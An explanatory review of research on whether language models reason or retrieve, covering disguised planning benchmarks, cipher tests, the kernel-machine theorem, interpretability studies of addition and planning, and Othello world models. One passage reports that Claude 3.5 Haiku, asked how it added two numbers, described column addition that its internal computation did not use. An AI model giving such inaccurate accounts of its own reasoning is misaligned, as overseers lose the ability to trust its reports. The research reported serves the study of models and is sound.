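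Domingos (2020) proves in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent always produces something close to a kernel machine. A kernel machine stores training examples and answers a new question by measuring how similar the question is to each example and adding up the examples' contributions.

| Account | What it leads us to expect | What would refute it |
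|---|---|---|
| Chiang: a blurry copy of the web | Errors where detail is missing, and little use on material unlike anything on the web | Good answers about material that was never on the web |
| Chollet: a store of programs to blend | Success near familiar tasks and failure on tasks that need a new kind of program | Reliable success on tasks that no blend of familiar ones would solve |
| Kambhampati: approximate retrieval | Plans fail when the names in a problem change, even if the rules stay the same | Equal success on new problems with the names disguised |
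| Domingos: a kernel machine | Accuracy falls as questions get further from the training examples | A mistake in the proof, or training that doesn't meet its assumptions |

### Planning with the names disguised

Kambhampati's account is the easiest to test. Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which a hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. To get block A onto block B, the hand picks up A and stacks it on B. Mystery Blocksworld, a version from Kambhampati's group, keeps the same rules but changes the names, so the plan might read "zorp A, flim A B". The prompt gives all the rules under the new names. Renaming doesn't affect ordinary planning software, which doesn't use the meaning of "pick up", but it removes the familiar words that cue a model relying on remembered text about stacking blocks.

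Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured the effect of names alone by giving Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model from Alibaba, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced by meaningless ones. The model solved 27 problems with the original names, then 25, 19 and 15 as the share of new names rose to three quarters, and 16 when every name was new. The extra failures were malformed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow at that point, so some of the drop may come from trouble copying strange names rather than from trouble planning. But a system that worked only from the rules would have solved just as many problems with the new names.

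Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave newer models a much harder test. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, while the usual Blocksworld test for language models stops at five. A disguised version replaced the names of actions, relations and objects with random strings. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

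| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 performed as Kambhampati's account predicts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its solutions and nearly matched a program built for planning. On the Blocksworld problems alone, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 45 with disguised names and 35 with ordinary ones.

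Training on similar problems could still have helped. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. If its success depended on recognizing the domain, its number of solutions should have fallen much more in the four it didn't identify. The number fell by seven in both groups, from 141 to 134 in the unidentified domains and from 104 to 97 in the identified ones. A model might recognize a domain without writing that down, but the comparison gives no sign that recognition contributed much to its success.

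Disguising the problems still made them harder to solve. GPT-5 lost a quarter of its solutions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

A defender of approximate retrieval has two possible replies. One is that these models learned to reason through reinforcement learning and are no longer the kind of system the account described. That is fair, but it turns a claim about language models into a claim about one way of training them. The other is that the newer models retrieve methods instead of plans. In Blocksworld, Gemini often uses the well-known strategy of moving every block to the table and then building the goal from scratch, which works for any number of blocks. But if recalling a general method counts as approximate retrieval, a child who uses column addition is also retrieving, and no score could count against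 the account. The original account could be tested, and it was right about models up to GPT-4.1 and wrong about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Ciphers and probable answers

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting probable text, so R. Thomas McCoy and his colleagues expected models to do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter.

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". Anyone who knows the shift can decode a strange sentence as reliably as a common one. But *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 sometimes replaced the hidden message with a well-known saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do." The model also produced sentences about ciphers and code breakers when the message was about something else, apparently because the instructions had used those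 words.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. It also did better when the answer was probable in translating from Pig Latin, reversing lists of words and swapping articles with the words before them. On all four tasks, it tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

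o1 lost much less accuracy than earlier models did on rare versions of common tasks. It made acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first (99.9% against 100%). On harder tasks, though, o1 did better on the common versions. It sorted lists of words that all began with "i" better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded improbable messages better when their letters had been shifted by 13 places, which is common online, than when they had been shifted by 12.

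The pattern makes sense if a model combines the decoded letters with what people usually write. Suppose a message contains the phrase "our way of thanking", and decoding alone gives "thanking" a 60% probability and "thinking" 40%. If "thinking" is twenty times as common in that position, the odds in its favor become 0.4 × 20 to 0.6 × 1, and the model should give the wrong word a 93% probability. Combining evidence this way works well for smudged handwriting but badly for a cipher, where careful decoding settles every letter and there is no need to guess from what people usually write.

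Models remain sensitive to probability even when they reason step by step. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which McCoy and colleagues cite as evidence for this, tested words from five bands of probability at all 25 possible cipher shifts.

McCoy and colleagues made a prediction that could easily have failed, and it held for all six models they compared. This is evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect on models, which is a weaker claim than that models retrieve their answers. But o1 decoded nearly half of the least probable messages, which are unlikely to appear anywhere on the web. The study is from 2024, and there doesn't seem to be a published replication on later reasoning models.

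### What the kernel theorem proves

Domingos's theorem is sometimes taken as proof that neural networks only compare new questions with old ones. The argument is short:

1. In each tiny step of gradient descent, the parameters w change in the direction −∇L, where L is the total loss.
2. The step changes the model's answer y(x) to a question x by the product of ∇y(x), which measures how sensitive the answer is to each parameter, and the change in the parameters.
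3. The loss is a sum over training examples, so this change is also a sum, with one term for each example.
4. Adding up all the steps gives the final answer:

y(x) = y₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ · (∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)) dt

Here y₀ is the untrained model's answer, and L′ᵢ measures how wrong the model is on example i at that moment. The product ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) is the "similarity" between the question and the example. It is large when a parameter change that alters one answer also alters the other.

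Domingos describes a kernel machine as a method that "simply memorizes the data" and concludes that the weights of a deep network are a superposition of its training examples. This rules out little, as a model with only two parameters shows. The model answers a + b with w₁·a + w₂·b. Both parameters start at 0, and the training set contains only 1 + 0 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1. For this model, the similarity between two sums is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers, so 17 + 25 has a similarity of 17 to the first example and 25 to the second. With the usual squared-error loss, the error summed over training is 1 for each example, so the model's answer is 17 × 1 + 25 × 1 = 42.

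This model is a kernel machine exactly as the theorem describes, and after training on two examples it adds numbers of any size correctly, including 1,725 and 2,580. Unlike a language model, it receives numbers as quantities, so it isn't a model of how ChatGPT adds. The theorem shows that every answer can be written as a sum over training examples, but not whether the model has learned a rule or how far that rule generalizes.

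Domingos himself also notes limits to the theorem. It holds exactly only for infinitely small steps, and he left its extension to further variants of gradient descent as an open problem. The theorem's weights on stored examples also depend on the question, whereas those in an ordinary kernel machine are fixed. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) extended the result to steps of ordinary size, with an error that grows with the squares of the step sizes, but found the weights' dependence on the question hard to interpret. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends the result to step sizes that change during training.

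A more basic problem is that the network's own gradients define the similarity between examples, and those gradients change as it learns. The similarity measure therefore already includes whatever the network comes to represent, such as the position of Paris.

Domingos expects accuracy to fall as questions move away from the training examples. Courtois and colleagues found this when they trained a network to recover a shape from its boundary, but their networks solved simpler tasks perfectly. The theorem applies to both kinds of network, so it can't have predicted this difference, and it is compatible with any result about what models can do.

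### What counts as "between"

The claim that networks only interpolate has a similar problem. A question to a language model has thousands of features, so we need to define when one question lies "between" others. The meaning is clear enough for 17 + 25, since 17 lies between 15 and 20.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard definition of interpolation. A model interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, meaning the input is a weighted average of them. The convex hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle.

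With many dimensions, almost no new points lie inside the convex hull of the training examples. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point will probably fall outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. That is about 50 examples for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100. Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took a trained network that describes each image with 512 numbers, kept only 30 of them, and compared 100,000 test images with about a million training images. Only 1% of the test images fell inside the hull. Since networks classify such images well, the team concluded that the networks must always be extrapolating, and that being inside the hull does little to predict whether a model will answer correctly.

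Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that they looked for the hull in the wrong space. For example, two training points might lie a quarter of a circle apart, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point halfway along the arc, at about (0.71, 0.71), isn't on the straight line between them, so it lies outside their hull in the plane. But if position is measured by angle around the circle, it lies exactly between them.

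To find the equivalent of the circle inside a network, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the first network's last hidden layer and then reconstruct them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In this smaller space, most test images did lie inside the hull, and the more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions. But an image's distance from the nearest training examples still predicted errors better than whether it lay inside the hull. These were small networks that classified handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the results don't directly establish anything about language models.

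The claim that a model "only interpolates" is incomplete, because whether a question falls within the training data depends on how questions are compared. Suppose a model has been trained only on sums of two-digit numbers. The sum 1,725 + 2,580 is far outside its training set if sums are compared by size, but inside it if they are compared digit by digit, because the training sums included 5 + 0, 2 + 8, 7 + 5 and 1 + 2. A model that solves it by column addition is extrapolating in size and interpolating in digits. The claim can be tested as a prediction only if the person making it specifies the space used for comparison, or at least which questions count as far away, before seeing the results.

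Chollet's account needs the same kind of commitment. He says networks are capable of "local generalization", which Bonnasse-Gahot explains as accuracy that depends on closeness to the training data and doesn't collapse at the edge of the hull. Without a measure of closeness, a defender could explain any success by saying that the task was near some stored program. Chollet has reduced this problem by designing the ARC puzzles, which are meant to be unlike familiar tasks, so his account could still be proved wrong. The section on tests that could settle the question covers how models score on them.

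### Making sense of nonsense words

A blurry copy of the web should be no help with a text that was never on the web in any form. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) tested something close to this in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*. They replaced most of the content words in a passage, such as nouns and verbs, with random made-up ones, but kept the word order, endings such as "-ing", and small words such as "the" and "with". Then they asked models to translate the passage into English.

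One passage came from an American football story tested on the day it appeared, so the model couldn't have trained on it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated "in which he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs with the Phlal" as "in which he had 88 receptions for 884 yards with the Eagles". The team was the Dolphins, but the rest is right. A sentence from an unpublished story, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", became "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair". That nonsense sentence means nothing alone, and the model could translate it only because the surrounding sentences, though just as full of nonsense, narrowed down what it could be about.

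The errors are informative too. Where the football story criticized "seven years of relative mediocrity", Gemini wrote of "earlier seasons of steady growth". OpenAI's o3 translated a post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw into a question about the flavouring MSG in the United States. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas restored the word "Netherlands", o3 came much closer, only mistaking the pork for smoked beef.

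So the models recovered the kind of situation and filled in the details that usually go with it. In the cipher experiments, models also filled in probable words, and this caused their errors. Probable guesses can only introduce errors there because a cipher fixes every letter. A nonsense text leaves most of the details open, so probable guesses are the best available.

These examples were selected, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas say that a full report of their results is still to come, so it isn't known how often such translations succeed. Even so, a few good ones are enough to rule out a simple look-up, since no database has an entry for "dwushed". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas reverse Chiang's comparison of a model to a blurry copy of the web. They say that models have learned patterns that let them "deblur" the web, much as a reader can make out a smudged word from the rest of its sentence.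 Chiang's account still holds if "a blurry copy" can include patterns general enough to restore a story published that morning. But then it no longer gives us reason to expect models to fail on new material, which was its only testable prediction.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also argue that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. Adults who can correctly define an even number sometimes judge 798 to be odd, and people who agree that any three-sided polygon is a triangle leave out lopsided ones when picking triangles from a set of pictures. In their view, people can reason rigorously mostly because tools such as written numerals, diagrams and language extend what a pattern-matching mind can do.

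This doesn't establish that models understand, since a model could have one ingredient of understanding and lack others. Their version of pattern matching is also so broad that it's hard to think of a result it would exclude. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* compares calling a language model a pattern matcher to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course.

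## What computations have been found inside models?

Calling a language model a pattern matcher doesn't explain how it gets 42 from 17 + 25. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability look inside the network to find out. They can read every number in the network, change any of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain. But a large model has billions of numbers, and none of them is labeled.

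Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's, and layers called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) process each list separately. Finally, the network turns the last token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next.

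### Locate, describe, test

To find a computation inside a model, researchers first locate the components that affect its output. For example, they might run the model on 17 + 25 and on 17 + 26, copy one component's activity from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer moves from 42 towards 43. If it does, the answer depends on something that component carries. They then describe what the component computes, such as "this neuron is active when the sum ends in 2". Finally, they test the description with a causal intervention, changing the component's activity to see whether the output changes as predicted. Without this test, the description may fit something the network never uses.

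A circuit is a set of model components that do a job together. It is necessary for an ability if removing it destroys the ability, and sufficient if the ability survives when researchers disable everything else. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) offers evidence that the circuits two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, use to solve small logic problems are both necessary and sufficient.

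### How a small network learned to add

The most complete example comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which counting restarts at 0 after 112. For example, 17 + 25 is 42, but 100 + 25 is 12. Each number was a separate token, so the input didn't indicate that 18 comes after 17. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training and the rest for testing.

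The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking, which the section on definitions introduced as possible evidence of compression.

To see how the trained network adds, imagine the 113 numbers spaced evenly around a circle, so that each number is an angle. Adding 17 and 25 then means turning by the first angle and then by the second. The network uses several such circles at once. On circle *k*, the number *a* has the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of the two angles and combines them with identities from school trigonometry:

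cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer *c* a score, where the α's are fixed weights:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ · cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

If *c* is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. The angle is then zero or a whole number of turns, so its cosine is 1, the maximum. Any other *c* gives a lower cosine on every circle.

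The network needs several circles because a single circle barely separates some answers. It used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 17 + 25, the circle with k = 14 gives the right answer, 42, a score of 1 and the wrong answer, 50, a score of 0.998. But if all five circles have equal weight, 42 scores 5 and 50 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing the network's scores with scores from the formula. The loss on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula predicted the answers better than the network did, and what it left out was noise. They also deleted only the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines for the five circles. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

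Once the team knew the method, they could look for it earlier in training using two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything from the scores except the five circles, so it falls as the circle method starts to work. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums after deleting only the five circles. Memorized answers hardly depend on the circles, so this loss rises as the network switches from memory to the circles.

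| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | Low |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Low |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Jumps to nearly 100% |

The network had therefore built most of the general method before any test score improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorized answers, which act as noise that drowns out the general method until cleanup removes them. Weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller parameters during training, causes the cleanup because the circles need smaller parameters than a table of memorized sums. The networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar. The delay also disappeared when there was enough training data.

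Someone who tested this network after 9,000 passes would reasonably have concluded that it had only memorized its training sums. But this doesn't show that every network that seems to memorize is learning a rule, or that all networks learn the same rule. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention have learned modular addition by a method that doesn't use these identities, but *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the circle method in a network that generates images of the answers.

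### Three accounts of how large models add

Language models learn to add ordinary numbers from text that is mostly about other things. Three teams have studied how they do it but have not agreed on a description.

Nikankin and colleagues traced the partial rules in their "bag of heuristics" to individual neurons. They classify one as a detector for results between 4 and 6. The tokens it promotes most are "5", "005" and "05", but also the unrelated "948" and "891". Other neurons presumably outweigh its effect on those two tokens.

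In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that models use something like the circle method. In their account, a model represents a number as a point on a helix, a circle that also climbs, whose position gives both the number's rough size and its place in a repeating cycle. Middle layers combine the helices for *a* and *b* into a helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. At some layers, the helix for *a* + *b* described the model's activity better with 9 parameters than a general-purpose statistical summary did with 27.

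"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports an a + b helix in three models and presents it as compelling evidence that all three add by manipulating helices. That seems too strong. The helix shows that the models represent the sum, but a collection of simple rules could also produce that representation.

The third account is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company released in October 2024. The researchers built a more readable copy of the model by replacing the neurons of its MLPs with 30 million features, which are signals like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. For a given prompt, they traced which features drove which others. The copy is only approximate, so they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the same features in the real model.

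For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to "the sum is about 92". The other computes only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. These paths closely resemble the partial rules described for 17 + 25 in the first section.

The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the volume number plus 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model changed the year to 1998. This is the change expected if the model was calculating the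 year, but not if it was only remembering the citation.

The three accounts may overlap. A number's last digit is its position on a circle of ten, so a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be detecting a position on a helix. None of the teams found column addition, and they disagree mainly about whether a model combines the two numbers with one rule or many small ones. Under the compression account, one rule would be better evidence of understanding. The teams mostly studied different models, so each could be right about its own.

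When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95, though, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is column addition. The team traced this answer of 95 as well and found the same two paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human-written explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. The mismatch means that asking a model how it solved a problem is a poor way to find out. It doesn't mean the model is bad at adding, since people can't accurately describe how they recognize a face either.

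### Two-step facts and planned rhymes

In the same study, Lindsey and colleagues looked at a question that takes two facts to answer. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have seen Dallas, "capital" and Austin together often enough. The researchers found both a chain through features for Texas and a shortcut that bypasses them.

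They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, since the prompt hadn't changed. The model must have memorized that Austin is the capital of Texas, but it didn't need to memorize an answer to the whole question.

Claude can plan a rhyme before it writes the line. Researchers asked it for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, since it writes one token at a time. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model changed the words leading up to the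 rhyme to suit "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

A model that outputs one token at a time can still choose a later word in advance and write towards it. How often this happens is less clear. The team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some of the planning.

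Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture a small part of what the model does. The method also doesn't explain why attention moves information where it does. The published cases show that the mechanisms they describe exist, but not that they are typical.

### The global workspace paper

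*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July, looks for something more general than a circuit for one task. It draws on a theory of the human brain in which most processing is automatic and separate, but a small amount of information enters a shared "workspace" that many processes can use and that people can report on. The researchers claim that Claude models have developed something similar, but take no position on whether the models have experiences.

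Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, now or later:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the list of numbers at some layer. J measures how a small change in h would change the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts and over all later positions in the text. The function norm rescales the numbers, W (the model's usual last step) turns them into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to output as words, rather than only what h leads to in one context.

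When a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens lists "spider" in the model's middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

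Other tasks didn't depend on these concepts. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for hello. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers then removed the ten most active lens directions at each position. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments hardly fell, while accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero when they did this across many layers. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could keep intermediate results in the text instead of the workspace.

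This suggests that one model can handle some tasks by routine and others by combining concepts it has worked out along the way. If so, asking whether "the model" matches patterns is too coarse. The results are mixed, though. To test whether many processes can use the same concept, the researchers swapped one concept for another, such as China for France, and asked for the capital, the language and so on. The model's top answer was correct for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps of number words worked least often.

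In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited before publication, four researchers on AI consciousness write that the findings point strongly away from the view that language models are stochastic parrots that only repeat learned associations. Their conclusion counts against the strong parrot hypothesis, though not against Bender's own view.

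The same four doubt that "global workspace" is the right name. In the theory, a workspace connects specialized modules, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't show that Claude has such modules. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but point out that the brain's workspace keeps information active through feedback loops that the model largely lacks. The brain's workspace also holds three or four items, while the model's holds about 25 active words, though later analysis reduced those to around six ideas.

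Neel Nanda, who led the grokking study and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, questions whether the two-step results show that a model works through intermediate steps. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might not identify France first. It could add a general "Frenchness" to "capital city" and arrive at Paris in one step, and swapping France for another country would still change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this by swapping the final answers as well. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model works out the concept first. Nanda accepts this conclusion for Claude.

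Nanda also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, and reports in his commentary that several of the main results held up, some of them weakly. But on two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the one-step explanation remains possible for Qwen. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which he says may be because his team made a mistake or because Qwen is a weaker model.

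Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, and that it produces a list of words without the relations between them. So it might produce the same list after a model reads "the dog bit the man" as after it reads "the man bit the dog." The researchers also can't predict which tasks will need the workspace.

Anthropic trains and sells the models it studied here, and outsiders can't download them to repeat the experiments. Its researchers publish their methods in enough detail for others to try them on open models, as Nanda did. But when a result appears in Claude and not in Qwen, as with the arithmetic, outsiders can't tell whether the models differ or the original finding was wrong.

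## Do models build internal models of the world?

A model asked to add 17 and 25 has everything it needs in the question. Directions, games and stories are harder to follow because the text reports a series of changes, and the reader has to keep track of the resulting situation. Suppose a robot starts on the first of five squares in a corridor, and the text records only its steps: right, right, left, right. The robot is now on square 3, which the text never mentions.

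Researchers who want to know whether a network keeps track of such things usually ask whether it has a "world model". As *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out, the phrase has no precise definition, and the findings are mixed. It helps to keep two senses apart:

- In the **weak sense**, a network has a world model if somebody can read information about the world from its internal activity. In the corridor, that means working out the robot's square from the network's numbers.
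- In the **strong sense**, the network has a coherent state and rules for changing it, and these drive its output. It must treat all series of steps that end on square 3 alike, distinguish them from series that end on square 2, and use the square to predict which steps can follow.

The weak sense of "world model" is easy to satisfy. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera. On the paper's definition, the robot's network uses a world model if we can split its calculation into two stages, where the first turns the camera picture into a simplified state, such as the robot's place on a floor plan, and the second uses that state to control the motors. The paper adds conditions to exclude world models that follow trivially from the data or the task. For instance, a network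 that merely copied the picture would also contain the robot's position.

Much of the evidence falls between the two senses. It shows that a network uses some information about the world, but not that this information forms a coherent whole.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a world model in a network trained only on records of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A record lists only the squares played, such as "E3", without the colours or the flips, so a reader has to work out where each colour's discs are to know which moves are legal.

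The team trained one eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. Neither network received the rules. On new games, the top prediction of the network trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To test for memorization, the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still 0.02%.

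They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the network's activity, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe with an extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time when reading from the best layer of the network trained on random games.

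However, a probe with its own layer can do some calculation, so it could have worked out the board from the list of moves without the network representing the board. To check, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activity carries some information about the moves but nothing learned. That probe was wrong about 26% of the time, so most of the improvement came from what the trained network had learned.

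Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more general check for probes of language models. Researchers give each word a random label, so that the labels have no connection with anything the network could have learned. A probe that learns them anyway must be doing the work itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

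selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe identifies nouns and verbs with 97% accuracy but also learns random labels with 92% accuracy. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the network. A probe that scores 96% on the real labels and 70% on the random ones is better evidence, despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than more complex ones with similar accuracy on this kind of task.

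*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks can be a poor comparison. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe memorizes the label for each word. Low selectivity may then mean only that the control task was easy to memorize.

Control probes help to establish a world model in the weak sense, but they can't show whether the network uses the information. Li and colleagues tested this with a causal intervention. They altered the network's activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They counted both illegal moves the network predicted and legal ones it missed as errors. Across 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its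 predictions had not changed.

The team repeated the test with 1,000 altered boards that cannot arise in any legal game, and the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network could not have learned from game records which moves follow on such boards, so a memorized link between sequences and moves can't explain the low error rate.

The following year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they labeled each disc black or white, while the network records it as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, a linear probe read the board with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. The players swap roles after every move, so a fixed weighting of the network's activations that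 detects "mine" cannot also detect "black" on every turn. Adding the direction for "mine" to the activations was enough to make the network treat a disc as flipped, with an average of 0.10 errors per position in its predicted legal moves.

This also weakens the suspicion that the probe, rather than the model, works out the board, since a linear probe can do very little computation. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

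### One rule or many

A person can follow an Othello game by applying one rule for flipping discs after every move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report posted online in 2024, argues that Othello-GPT instead uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if a player has just taken a particular corner, and the next two squares in a line hold an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own, the opponent's disc has flipped. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also has a single compact method, but thought it unlikely.

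Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often identified all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than it did the whole board. Late in the game, most squares are full and most of the empty ones are legal, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions at that stage, which suggests the network uses the shortcuts alongside its internal board.

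A commenter on the 2024 post replied that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this network could do. An Othello game can last 60 moves, and a network with eight layers can't update the board once per move. If the commenter is right, the local rules result from the network's limited depth, and a deeper network might learn a neater method.

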